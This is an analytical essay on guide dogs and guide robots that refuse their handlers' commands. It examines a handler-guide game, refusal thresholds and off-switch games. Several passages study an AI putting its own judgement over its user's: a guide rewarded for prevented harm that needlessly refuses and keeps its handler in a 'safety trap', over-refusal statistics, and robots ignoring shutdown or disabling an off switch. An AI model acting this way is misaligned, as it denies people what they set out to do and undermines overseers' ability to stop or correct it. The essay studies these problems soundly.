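If the handle has a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a handler who pushes it forward 10 cm feels 10 newtons of resistance, roughly the weight of a litre of water. She would notice this but could easily overcome it. At 1,000 newtons per metre, the same push would meet 100 newtons and might make her stumble. A handler who is drifting towards the edge of the pavement needs only gentle resistance, but a passing car may call for an emergency stop. The right amount of force also depends on the person, since some blind people have poor balance. In the conference talk *Bad AI, Good AI*, Mirsky (2025) still listed close physical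 interaction as a research problem for guide robots, along with reasoning about others' goals and choosing when to interrupt.

### Why a fixed safety limit does not count

Some wheelchairs will not drive into a wall however hard the user pushes the joystick. Mirsky and Stone do not count this as intelligent disobedience, because the wheelchair does not reason about the user's goal. It responds the same way to someone who is about to crash and someone who wants to park against the wall. Software that understood the goal could stop the first person and help the second. By this standard, the emergency stop on the guide robot Summer does not count either.

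The examples in Mirsky and Stone's *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (2021) suggest what they would count as intelligent disobedience. A wheelchair crossing a congested road should slow down even when there is no immediate danger and its user keeps accelerating. A smart cane should direct its user to another route if hers is blocked. The cane's advice involves no safety issue, so it falls outside the guide dog schools' sense of the term. But the cane needs to know where its user wants to go.

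A dog's trained traffic check does not clearly pass this test. A dog that refuses "forward" because of a turning car usually doesn't know where its handler is going, and it would refuse in the same way wherever she was going. On a strict reading, guide dogs do not show intelligent disobedience at kerbs, even though their behaviour inspired the idea.

If it were enough that the instructors reasoned about handlers' goals when they designed the lessons, the wheelchair would qualify too, because engineers thought about users' goals when they programmed it to stop at walls.

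A better defence is that the dog is more flexible. It can stop, back up or speed up, while the wheelchair's limit can only stop the wheelchair. This is an advantage, but the dog is adjusting to the vehicle, not to what its handler wants.

The dog might still pass if carrying out the command "forward" counted as the handler's goal. Guide Dogs for the Blind expects a dog that hears a command to scan its surroundings and decide how best to carry it out. A dog steering round a letter box does this, but it is obeying the command, so guide dogs seem to come closest to reasoning about a goal when they are obeying rather than refusing.

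Slavkovik and colleagues use a broader definition. They count a machine as deliberately non-compliant even if it only refuses commands from a fixed set, such as any command it receives in an unsafe environment. They consider this approach simple but not very robust. Other machines in their classification run a series of checks when something crosses a threshold, or learn which commands to question. A trained dog is closest to the machines that learn. The broader definition is better for comparing existing refusals because it covers both the dog and the wheelchair, while Mirsky and Stone's is a better goal for engineers because it requires an ability that a simple safety stop lacks.

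### Intelligent disobedience among rebel agents

In *AI Rebel Agents*, Coman and Aha (2018) call an intelligent agent a "rebel agent" if it can oppose goals or plans that others assign to it, or others' attitudes and behaviour. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes such agents as deliberately departing from a user's goals when doing so leads to safer or otherwise better outcomes.

Mirsky and Stone place intelligent disobedience within this larger group as rebellion that is altruistic, proactive and intended by design. The altruism requirement excludes a robot that takes a detour to gather research data, even though their earlier paper allows data collection as a global objective. A robot that misunderstands a command doesn't qualify either, because its disobedience isn't intended by design.

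"Proactive" fits less well. In *The AI Rebellion*, Aha and Coman (2017) call rebellion reactive when an agent rejects someone's request, and proactive when the agent starts the exchange itself. A dog that refuses "forward" is reactive, while a dog that pulls its handler back from a car in the middle of the road, when she has said nothing, is proactive. Aha and Coman also observe that rebellion usually starts from a difference in information, but they count an agent's own motives as information, so their idea is broader than a perceptual gap.

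Mirsky and Stone also noticed a gap in their own framework when they compared it with Coman and Aha's. Coman and Aha consider how an agent carries out its rebellion and how it responds to the other party's reaction, while the five steps cover little of either. A guide robot would need both, since the handler may say "hop up" again. The designers would have to decide whether a repeated command changes anything and what the robot should do if the handler lets go of the handle.

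### The levels of disobedience

Mirsky's 2025 paper adapts the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars to artificial agents in general and describes what disobedience would mean at each level.

| Level | What the agent can do | What disobedience would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Follow a fixed routine | Only apparent disobedience, caused by a fault or misunderstanding |
| 1: support | Support what the user does | Interrupting or correcting the user without being asked |
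| 2: occasional autonomy | Do well-defined sub-tasks alone | Ignoring a command, as when a guide dog refuses to cross |
| 3: limited autonomy | Work alone in some conditions and hand back control | Taking control for a time, as when a guide dog pulls away from an obstacle |
| 4: full autonomy under constraints | Work alone unless a person overrides it | Breaking a constraint, as when a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to remove explosives from a fire |
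| 5: full autonomy | Work alone in all conditions | Rejecting its whole mission |

A higher-level action can be a smaller override. Pulling the handler along a different path has a higher level than refusing to cross, and it seems like the bigger override because it is a takeover rather than a veto. But when a dog steers around a routine obstacle, it is doing what the handler meant by "forward", and she may hardly notice. Refusing to cross contradicts her directly, even though it has the lower level.

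Mirsky's other examples have similar problems. At level 1, the user is supposed to decide whether to accept a correction, but the example of disobedience is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has rejected the change. That seems a bigger override than the level 2 example, a robotic vacuum cleaner that refuses to continue when a small animal is in its path. One level 3 example is a veto, in which a surgical robot pauses a human operator's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding.

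The levels are better at showing what kind of thing the agent overrides: roughly, a user's preference at level 1, a command at level 2, the user's control of the task at level 3, a standing constraint at level 4 and the mission at level 5. Designers need to decide which of these a machine may override. They also need to know how long the override lasts, how easily the user can reverse it and how serious a mistake would be, which the levels don't show. For example, level 3 would include both a dog that needlessly steers its handler round a puddle, adding a few steps to her walk, and one that needlessly drags her backwards in the middle of a road, which might put her in front of another car.

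A dog can move from level 2 to level 3 during one crossing, so a level describes a single act better than it describes the dog. Mirsky contrasts the scale with an older one by Beer and colleagues, which has ten levels and focuses on how a person and a robot divide sensing, planning and acting. The older scale would suit a guide dog team better in one respect, because the handler can do nearly all the planning while the dog does most of the looking.

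### Mirsky's three limits

Mirsky suggests that research on disobedient agents should begin with three limits: the agent fully shares its human teammate's objectives, its designers clearly define where it may act alone, and humans keep ultimate control.

Assuming that the handler and robot share objectives makes the problem much simpler, because they will then disagree mainly when they perceive or predict different things. This is why Mirsky recommends starting with cooperative settings such as guide robots and leaving law enforcement for later. Even with a guide robot, however, the assumption might not hold. The handler and the robot's designers could both want the handler to be safe but disagree about how much risk is worth taking to catch a bus.

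Clear boundaries are also hard to define. Mirsky gives the example that a robot moving among people should always avoid collisions, but the same paper argues that strict avoidance can make robots overcautious and that people sometimes want contact, as when a nurse takes medicine from a delivery robot. A guide robot that could never brush against anyone would get stuck in crowds, as Spot did. A rule against injuring people would allow such contact, but the boundary would be less clear because the robot would have to judge how much contact is harmless.

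Mirsky gives ultimate control to human designers, who set the thresholds for when the robot may act. Mirsky and Stone say these designers become accountable for what happens when the robot overrides its handler. This gives the handler no control at the kerb, where the robot can still make the final decision.

Slavkovik and colleagues would let users overrule some refusals if the users have the authority and accept liability, but they contradict themselves about guide robots. They write that when a robot guide dog refuses to cross because a driver is running a red light, the user should have no choice. Yet in their summary table, users can override a refusal that is meant to protect them. One way to reconcile the two would be for the robot to tell its handler about the car before accepting an override, so that she has the same information as the robot when she decides.

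## Refusal modelled as a game between handler and guide

Mirsky and Stone's five-step procedure is written in words, so it cannot show whether a guide that follows its own incentives would refuse the right commands. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Benedikt Hornig and Reuth Mirsky (2026) study that question with a mathematical game in which a handler gives commands, a guide obeys or refuses each one, and both earn or lose points. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that a guide rewarded only for safety will refuse harmful commands and obey the rest, and that the handler will reach any goal she can reach safely. This conclusion holds for a single command but can fail on a longer walk.

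### The rules

Economists call this kind of game a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm chooses how much to produce and its rivals then respond. The leader moves first, and the follower sees that move before choosing its own. Solving the game means working out the follower's best reply to every possible move, then finding the leader's best move given those replies. Moving first is usually an advantage, because the follower has to take the leader's move as given. Here the handler leads and the guide follows, but the guide decides whether to carry out the handler's command.

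At each place on the walk, which the model calls a state, the handler's possible commands fall into three sets. Goal-reaching commands take her straight to her goal, harmful commands hurt her, and "other" commands do neither. The model represents the perceptual gap by letting the guide tell all three apart, while the handler recognises goal-reaching commands but cannot tell harmful commands from "other" ones.

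If the guide obeys, the pair move to the state the command leads to, with no element of chance. If it refuses, they stay where they are. The guide can therefore only veto a command, and cannot back up, speed up or choose another route. The game ends when the handler reaches her goal or comes to harm.

| Command | If the guide obeys | If the guide refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-reaching | Handler +1, guide 0 | Handler 0, guide −1 |
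| Harmful | Handler −1, guide 0 or −1 | Handler 0, guide +1 |
| Other | Handler 0, guide 0 | Handler 0, guide −1 |

The table has two values for a guide that obeys a harmful command because Hornig and Mirsky give two versions of the game. The basic version lists no penalty for obeying. In the second version, the guide loses a point. That version rewrites the game as a pair of Markov decision processes, the standard format for problems that software learns to solve by trial and error.

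### A single command

When the handler gives only one command, the guide's best reply is to refuse if the command is harmful and obey otherwise. In the table, refusing a harmful command earns the guide a point, while obeying it earns nothing or loses a point. Refusing any other command loses a point, while obeying it loses nothing.

The handler can predict that the guide will block any harmful command. If a command that reaches the goal is available, she recognises it, gives it and earns her point. If none is available, she gets zero whatever she says. Hornig and Mirsky therefore count every way of choosing a command in that situation as an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. The handler in the model has no reason to listen for traffic before she says "forward", but guide dog schools insist that real handlers do, because real dogs miss hazards.

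The paper contradicts itself about what the guide should do when a goal-reaching command is available. In the prose, the guide should refuse harmful "and all other actions", but in the formula in the same sentence, it obeys the "other" ones. The formula fits the payoffs, because the guide loses a point for refusing an "other" command and nothing for obeying it. The formula also agrees with the paper's conclusion, in which the guide obeys every command that is not harmful. If the guide followed the prose, a handler one step from her goal could do nothing except take that step.

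### Safety traps

On a longer walk the points add up, so where the handler goes next affects the guide's total. Hornig and Mirsky noticed that this could give the guide an incentive to enter what they call a safety trap, a set of states in which no command reaches the goal and every harmless command leads to another state in the set. The guide can keep the handler safe there indefinitely, but she never reaches the goal.

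Suppose a handler on her way to a café goes through a one-way gate on to a railway platform, and the exit is locked. She can walk safely up and down the platform or step off its dangerous edge. Each time she unknowingly proposes stepping off, the guide refuses and earns a point. If the platform had no dangerous edge, it would still meet the definition of a trap, but the guide would earn nothing there. In *Reuth Mirsky*, a profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, Mirsky makes the related point that an AI that does nothing can also be considered "safe".

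Hornig and Mirsky accept that the guide would rather be in a trap, but they argue that the handler can prevent this. When she is one step from the goal, she can repeat the goal-reaching command. The guide loses a point each time it refuses, so it does better to obey. They then apply the same reasoning to each earlier step, back to the start. They conclude that optimal play reaches the goal in finite time if the goal can be reached from the start.

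### A guide that blocks the way to the goal

The following counterexample is new and does not come from the paper, but it keeps to the paper's rules. A handler who wants to reach the café has three possible commands at the start, and she gives each with equal chance because they seem the same to her:

- **a** takes her through the one-way gate on to the platform, which is a safety trap.
- **b** takes her along the pavement to the café door, where her next command reaches the goal.
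- **c** takes her into a road full of traffic.

On the platform, half of the handler's commands are harmful. A point the guide earns one step later counts as 0.9 of a point now. This is called discounting and is common in such models.

At each step on the platform, the guide has an even chance of earning a point, and the pair then remain there. The value of the trap to the guide is therefore:

trap = 0.5 + 0.9 × trap, which gives trap = 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5

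Now suppose that the guide obeys a and refuses both b and c. Refusing b costs a point, refusing c earns one, and after either refusal the handler chooses again from the start:

start = ⅓ × (0.9 × 5) + ⅓ × (−1 + 0.9 × start) + ⅓ × (1 + 0.9 × start)

This simplifies to start = 1.5 + 0.6 × start, so the start is worth 3.75. To check that the guide could not do better, compare what it gets from each reply:

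| Command | Value of obeying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| a, to the platform | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | −1 + 0.9 × 3.75 = 2.375 |
| b, to the café door | 0 | −1 + 0.9 × 3.75 = 2.375 |
| c, into traffic | 0 or −1 | 1 + 0.9 × 3.75 = 4.375 |

The guide does best by obeying a and refusing b and c. It gives up a point to keep the handler away from the café door, because once she gets there the game is nearly over and the guide can earn nothing more. She always ends up on the platform, although the café is only two commands away. If the guide refused only c, she would reach the café half the time.

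The guide obeys only command *a*, which leads to the trap, so every command gives the handler a payoff of zero. She cannot do better by changing her strategy while the guide keeps to its own. The two strategies are therefore an equilibrium in which the pair never reaches the goal, although it is reachable.

Hornig and Mirsky leave out discounting for simplicity, but adding it did not cause the problem. Without discounting, an endless stay on the platform would be worth unlimited points. Even in a walk with a fixed number of commands and no discounting, the guide gains by refusing b whenever at least five commands remain, including the current one. Steeper discounting would help, because a guide that valued the next step at less than about 0.78 of the present one would obey b.

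The example depends on the handler having no memory. In a world that never changes, a handler who remembered would sensibly drop a command once the guide had refused it. Each harmful command could then earn the guide only one point, and a platform with one harmful and one harmless command would be worth about 0.9 instead of 5. However, she would also drop b if the guide had refused it, mistakenly believing that the pavement was dangerous.

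### What the handler would have to know

The proof goes wrong when it works back from the last step to earlier ones. Hornig and Mirsky have the handler choose among commands that will eventually lead to the goal, but under their rules she recognises only a command that reaches it immediately, so at the start she can't tell a, b and c apart.

If the handler could pick out b, the argument would work. She could repeat b until the guide gave in, since the guide would lose 10 points in total by refusing for ever and nothing by obeying. But she could not tell from the refusals whether she was repeating b or c, and if she insisted on c by mistake, the guide would gain 10 points by refusing for ever.

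A real handler navigates, so she would probably know that the café is not through the station gate, even if she could not see the traffic. Suppose that she rules out a and is equally likely to give b or c. The start is then worth about 0.91 to a guide that obeys b. Refusing b would be worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.91, or about −0.18, so the guide obeys and she reaches the café.

Knowing the route is not always enough, though. If the handler gives two harmful commands for every b, the guide earns an average of a third of a point per step by refusing all three, which makes the start worth 3.33. Refusing b is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 2, while obeying it is worth 0. By keeping the handler where she is, the guide creates a safety trap that is not on the map. With this discounting, it gains by doing so whenever more than about 56 per cent of her commands are harmful.

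The proof therefore guarantees that the handler reaches the goal only if she can distinguish commands that lead towards it from harmful commands and dead ends. A handler who could do this would have little need for a guide that refuses her commands.

### Removing the reward for prevented harm

A simpler remedy is to stop rewarding the guide for refusing harmful commands. Suppose it still loses a point for obeying a harmful command or refusing a harmless one, but can no longer gain any. The platform and the start are then both worth 0. Refusing b is worth −1 and obeying it is worth 0, so the guide obeys. It still refuses c, because it loses a point if it obeys and nothing if it refuses.

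This works only with the penalty from the second version of the game. In the basic version, a guide without the +1 would get zero whether it protected the handler or let her walk into traffic, so it would have no reason to prefer either.

The fault is a familiar one in reinforcement learning, where designers often add rewards to help software learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. A designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a reward for moving from s to s′ equal to

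γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount, 0.9 in the example. Adding such a reward never changes which behaviour is best. Any other kind of added reward might, unless the designer knows more about the problem. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, individual moves can still earn a positive reward, but software cannot raise its total by going round in a loop.

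The reward for prevented harm could be rewritten in this form by giving a potential of −1 to situations in which the guide faces a harmful command and 0 to all others. The guide would lose 0.9 points when a harmful command arrived and gain 1 point a step later, after it had responded to the command. These cancel out after discounting, so the guide could not profit from keeping the handler near danger. It would also gain the point if it obeyed the harmful command, so the penalty for harm would still have to give it a reason to refuse.

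In the published game, nothing offsets the +1 reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed finish. That is particularly awkward here because the handler wants the game to finish.

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) predates the game but is the closest thing to an experiment on it. Kuzmenko and Shvai trained simulated robots to respond to commands that might be risky. Their reward function also rewards justified refusals, but it penalises every refusal and rewards progress on the task. Over 100 simulated runs, a simple rule that refused above a fixed level of estimated risk made 10.6 refusals per run, of which 91 per cent were justified. A trained robot made 19.2, of which 78 per cent were justified, so it made roughly four needless refusals per run, compared with one for the rule.

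The extra caution did prevent harm, cutting the share of risky commands that ended in a safety violation from 25.8 per cent under the simple rule to 0.5 per cent with the trained robot. The robot also received small bonuses for explaining a refusal, so the reward for justified refusals may not be why it refused so often. In the simulation as Kuzmenko and Shvai describe it, the robot cannot cause more risky commands by steering the person somewhere dangerous, so it could not have learned the behaviour in the café example, whatever its reward.

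### Whether the guide needs to know the goal

The guide in the game earns nothing when the handler reaches her goal. Hornig and Mirsky see this as useful for engineers, because a real guide could concentrate on safety without knowing where the handler was going. This seems to conflict with the five-step procedure, in which Mirsky and Stone want the robot to be sure enough of both the handler's safety and her destination before it overrides the command "hop up". *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) keeps this requirement when it applies the procedure to a robot in an elderly care home.

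Part of the disagreement comes from scope. Hornig and Mirsky say they model only the objective of keeping the handler safe and the check for conflicts with it. They are right that the goal is irrelevant for a single command, because the guide gets the same points from a goal-reaching command as from an "other" one and only has to separate harmful commands from harmless ones.

On a longer walk, whether the handler reaches her goal depends on whether the map contains traps. Once the +1 is gone, the guide should refuse every harmful command and obey every harmless one. If it does, no harmless command leads into a trap, and the handler always has some chance of giving each available command, then she will eventually reach her goal. From any place she can get to, there is some chance that her next few commands will take her to the goal, and she can keep trying. The guide doesn't need to know anything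 about her destination, although the walk may be long.

If the map does contain a trap, the same guide will follow her into it. In the café example she ends up on the platform half the time, because *a* is harmless and the guide has no reason to refuse it. To warn her, the guide would have to know where she wanted to go, because the platform is a trap for someone looking for a café but the right place for someone catching a train.

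Even a guide that knew about the café might not hold her back. If it earned points when she arrived but still lost a point for refusing a harmless command, it would refuse the command only if her arrival were worth more than about 2.6 points to it. Otherwise, it would knowingly let her walk into the dead end. Refusing would mean overriding a harmless command because of what it believed she wanted, which goes beyond intelligent disobedience as guide dog schools use the term. It would do better to tell her that the exit is locked and let her decide, but the game allows it only to obey or refuse.

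*Moral Rebel Agents* shows in a simulation how knowledge of the task can improve a rescue vehicle's decisions about when to divert from its orders. The vehicle is ordered to fetch a victim called John before his time runs out, and it passes other victims on the way. One version of the software diverts whenever its formula predicts a better score, with 100 points for each person rescued and 100 off for each death. In the paper's worked example, this version goes to pick up Sheila and reaches John too late. A version that also avoids hazardous ground makes the same mistake. The "dutiful" version first checks whether a diversion would leave enough time for John, so it fetches him and then picks up a third victim, Max.

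Before following a harmless command, a guide could similarly check whether the handler could still reach her goal afterwards. This check is a good reason to infer her destination, although the guide can refuse command c without knowing it.

### What the game leaves out

The biggest simplification is that the world does not change, so waiting at the kerb never makes a crossing safe. Adding the car to the state would not fix this, because a refusal leaves the state unchanged and the car could never drive away.

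The game therefore does not cover the standard example of intelligent disobedience. It fits fixed hazards better, such as a hole in the pavement or the drop at the end of a platform. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that a guide dog's surroundings change and suggest studying this in later work.

The guide in the game also always knows which commands are harmful. Hornig and Mirsky note that a faulty guide might obey a harmful command, which would make a safety trap especially dangerous because a handler who stays in one keeps giving the guide new chances to make a mistake.

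The game also leaves out communication. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine should give reasons whenever it refuses, and should reconsider the command when the user responds. The handler in the game hears no reason. She could still infer that a refused command was dangerous if the guide refused only harmful commands, but not once it also has an incentive to refuse b.

The game also assumes that the handler always makes the best choice open to her. *Stackelberg Meta-Learning Based Shared Control for Assistive Driving* (Zhao and Zhu, 2024) makes weaker assumptions about people. It reverses the roles, so that the car's planning software leads and the driver follows. The driver does not always choose the best option, and makes decisions only at certain moments because people cannot react as fast as an onboard computer. A handler modelled in this way might repeat a refused command out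 of habit or give up too early.

Hornig and Mirsky propose the game as a basis for training software and for studying how people react to refusals, but they report no results for either use, and nobody else seems to have published a test of it. The ratings collected for Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation do not provide one. They come from 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, who read short scenarios in which every request was clearly risky, so none of them judged a needless refusal.

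A first test could be done in simulation, without people or robots. Researchers could train a guide on the café example, once with the reward for prevented harm and once without it, and compare how often it refuses b in each case.

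## Weighing a missed hazard against a needless refusal

The guide in Hornig and Mirsky's game always knows which commands are harmful, but a real guide has to act on a probability. It may see a car that could turn or go straight, or it may mistake a shadow for a hole in the pavement. It has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to justify refusing the command.

### The refusal threshold

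Suppose the guide estimates the probability of a hazard as p. Let H be the average harm when it misses a hazard, whether the driver brakes or the car hits someone. Let C be the harm from a needless refusal, such as a short delay.

If the guide obeys, the expected cost is p × H. If it refuses, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, because the refusal costs something only if the road was clear. (Waiting for a real car counts as free, since a handler who knew about the car would have waited anyway.) The guide should therefore refuse when

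p × H > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C ÷ (C + H)

If H is 1,000 and C is 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. A guide that is 99.8 per cent sure the road is clear should still refuse, because the remaining 0.2 per cent chance of a hazard is above the threshold.

A guide scored as in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* would take far bigger risks. If p is the probability that a command would lead to harm, then in the version with a penalty for harm, refusing the command is worth p − (1 − p) points on average and obeying it is worth −p. The guide should therefore refuse only when p is above a third, or above a half in the basic version. These thresholds make no difference within the game, where p is always 0 or 1. But if engineers used the same points to train a guide robot that could be wrong, it would learn to obey "forward" when there was a 30 per cent chance of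 a car.

### Four needless refusals for every real one

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a hazard at 1 in 200 of the crossings where the handler says "forward". The guide detects 95 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of clear roads. Over 20,000 crossings, this gives:

| | Guide refuses | Guide obeys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 95 | 5 | 100 |
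| Clear road | 398 | 19,502 | 19,900 |
| Total | 493 | 19,507 | 20,000 |

Only 95 of the 493 refusals, or about 19 per cent, are warranted. Clear roads are so common that refusing at 2 per cent of them produces more refusals than refusing at 95 per cent of the hazards. But a 19 per cent chance of a hazard is almost 200 times the threshold for refusing, so the guide is right to refuse every time. If the guide always obeyed, the total harm to the handler would be 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. With this guide, five missed hazards and 398 needless refusals bring the total to 5,398.

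It may not feel that way to the handler. If she crosses ten roads a day, she gets a needless refusal about every five days and a warranted one about every three weeks. She may decide that the guide balks for no reason and start to override it. If she overrides one refusal in ten, without knowing which ones are warranted, the total loss nearly triples, to about 14,900.

A guide that detects fewer hazards might then protect her better. Suppose a second guide detects only 90 per cent of hazards but raises false alarms on just 0.2 per cent of clear roads. It refuses about 130 times, and 69 per cent of those refusals are warranted. If its handler always accepts them, the total loss is about 10,040. That is almost twice the loss for the first guide with a handler who trusts it, but the first guide is no longer better once its handler overrides about one refusal in 20.

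This is consistent with the threshold, because the 19 per cent is an average over strong and weak alarms. Suppose the second guide is the first on a stricter setting. The alarms it leaves out are 5 hazards and about 358 clear roads, so each has only a 1.4 per cent chance of being real. Refusing on these alarms is worthwhile when C is 1, but not when C is more than about 14. C could be that high if a needless refusal made the handler more likely to ignore the next warranted one. The simple rule that Kuzmenko and Shvai tested cannot adjust for this, because its threshold is fixed and it doesn't use signs of how much the person trusts the robot.

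### Repeating "forward"

When the handler repeats a refused command, the guide can treat it as evidence about the road. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, the chance of a hazard divided by the chance of a clear road:

new odds = old odds × P(she insists, given a hazard) ÷ P(she insists, given a clear road)

After the first guide's alarm, the odds of a hazard are 95 to 398, or 0.24. Suppose the handler listens again and repeats "forward" on 90 per cent of clear roads. A third of the hazards are silent cars, and she repeats the command just as often in front of those. She hears the other hazards and never repeats it for them, so she repeats it at 30 per cent of hazards overall. If she repeats the command, the odds of a hazard therefore fall to a third of what they were, and the chance of one drops from 19 to about 7 per cent.

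Her insistence is useful evidence, but 7 per cent is still more than 70 times the threshold, so the guide should keep refusing. If the hazard were a loose paving slab with an H of only 10, the threshold would be 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 per cent. The guide should then refuse the first command, at 19 per cent, and obey the second, at 7 per cent.

Repeating "forward" doesn't lower the estimated chance of a hazard from 7 per cent, because a handler who couldn't hear a silent car the first time still can't hear it the fifth time. Five commands would bring the chance just below 0.1 per cent only if each one independently cut the odds to a third.

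If the handler cannot detect the hazard, she is equally likely to insist whether it is there or not. The ratio is then 1, and the estimate stays at 19 per cent however firmly she insists. Jaxi's handler was in this position with the silent car.

To use the rule fully, a guide would have to know what its handler can perceive, and guide dogs do not seem to know this. Training them to ignore a handler's insistence in traffic is a reasonable approximation, because a missed hazard is so much worse than a needless refusal that even a handler with good hearing should rarely change the guide's decision.

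### Where the costs break the rule

The threshold holds only if the team is safe when the guide refuses. This is usually true at the kerb, but not in the middle of a road. If p is the chance of harm from going on and q is the chance of harm from standing still, the guide should stop only when p − q is more than about C ÷ H. Suppose going on carries a 2 per cent risk and stopping carries a 3 per cent risk, because another car is coming up the lane they are standing in. The guide should go on, even though 2 per cent is 20 times the threshold at the kerb. If backing up carries a 0.5 per cent risk, it should do that instead. The guide has to compare all the movements it could make, which is why dogs learn several responses for a traffic check.

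The rule also fails if H is very large. When the first guide in the example sees nothing wrong, there is still a 0.026 per cent chance that it has missed a hazard. This is below the threshold when H is 1,000, but above it when H is more than about 3,900. If a needless refusal costs half a minute, 3,900 of them add up to a day and a half of waiting. Many people would wait longer than that to avoid a collision, and the rule would then make their guides refuse every crossing.

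The mistake is in the value of C. A refusal delays the journey by only half a minute if the guide can expect to know more afterwards, for example because the car will have turned or driven past. A guide that refuses when it has seen nothing will probably still see nothing half a minute later, so C should be the loss of the whole journey.

### Letting the human decide

Slavkovik and colleagues point out that machines are sometimes wrong, so people should sometimes reject their refusals. The question is when a machine does better by leaving the decision to a person.

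*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to benefit a person but is unsure what she wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she either approves it or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to her, a value she knows and the robot doesn't. Switching off is worth 0.

Neth (2025) explains the result in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that she will approve, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

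Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting if the human always makes the right choice. It gains by waiting if it thinks the action could be good or bad for her.

Asking is less valuable when people make mistakes. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 18 − 26e, which is better than booking at once only if e is below about 31 per cent. Suppose Rob is more confident and puts the value of the hotel between −10 and 90. Booking is then worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice never makes mistakes, so an error rate of just over 1 per cent makes asking the worse choice. Neth points out that Rob could also cause the error by mishearing her "yes" as "no".

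Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × P

S is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises as U rises, and P is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting helps when the robot is unsure and her choices depend strongly on what is good for her. If her choices had nothing to do with U, the robot would gain nothing by waiting. Likewise, a handler's insistence is uninformative if she cannot detect the car.

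Their example of an unreliable human is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have a big red off switch. They add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's problem is limited reasoning. A blind handler can reason well, so a guide should defer to her about where to go. Her command is uninformative only about facts she can't perceive, such as a silent car turning across her path.

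The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows the value of the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which makes their version closer to a street crossing. They find that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone. Neither side knows that much at a kerb, where the guide may see a car that the handler can't hear, and the handler knows where she is going and how long the light will stay green.

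In their main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. The assistant knows whether the code is for an old or a new operating system, but only the person knows which system she has. The values of running the code are:

| | Old-system code | New-system code |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the person does best to approve only when she has the new system, and the average gain is 1. If the assistant instead runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average gain rises to 1.75, because she can tell from being asked which code it is. Similarly, if a guide steps off after "forward", the handler learns that it has not noticed a car.

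Garber and colleagues also show that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, there is a best strategy in which the human makes every decision. This is a good argument for guide robots that can talk, as long as there is time. But a more limited improvement in communication can make the AI defer less under the best strategy, as adding one more possible message does in some of their games. Their results assume that the human is perfectly rational and that asking her has no downside.

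Later papers disagree about how far to rely on the original result. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find that uncertainty about the human's preferences is still necessary for deference when the human is only partly rational. Neth argues that this uncertainty may not be enough, because a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case might prefer not to ask in case the answer misleads it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points to a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had admitted: a robot with another source of the same information might disable its off switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

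These papers are about a human's power to stop a machine, whereas a guide dog disobeys by refusing to start. A guide can refuse "forward" and still obey "halt", so the team leaves the kerb only if handler and guide agree. Obeying "halt" should not depend on the guide's calculation of what is best for the handler, because that calculation may be wrong.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives the example of a robot with a 10 per cent chance of a programming error in its goals. In half of those cases, it ignores a shutdown command and causes a loss of 50. This reduces the average result by 2.5, which is more than the robot could ever gain. If the programmers make it obey shutdown commands automatically, the person can get an average of 0.9. However, this protection fails if the robot can avoid situations where she can shut it down.

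### A wrong model of the handler

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that receives a series of orders and can obey each one or do something else. The person giving the orders knows what she values. The robot estimates her values from her orders, then chooses the action that is best according to that estimate. They define the robot's "autonomy advantage" as the extra value it produces compared with obeying every order.

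If the robot has a correct model of the person, its best strategy does at least as well on average as always obeying her, and does better if she sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences. The more often she makes such mistakes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

A robot with a wrong model of what matters to a person can do worse than one that follows every order. In the simulations, where each action had ten features that could matter to the person, this sometimes happened when the robot's model left out relevant features, which made it less obedient than it should have been. A robot that considered extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct model, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

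For example, a handler might take a longer route to avoid a noisy junction where she can't hear the traffic. A robot whose model covered only distance would treat her detours as mistakes and lead her straight to the junction. A robot that also tracked noise, slope and shade might have two features she didn't care about, but it could learn to ignore them.

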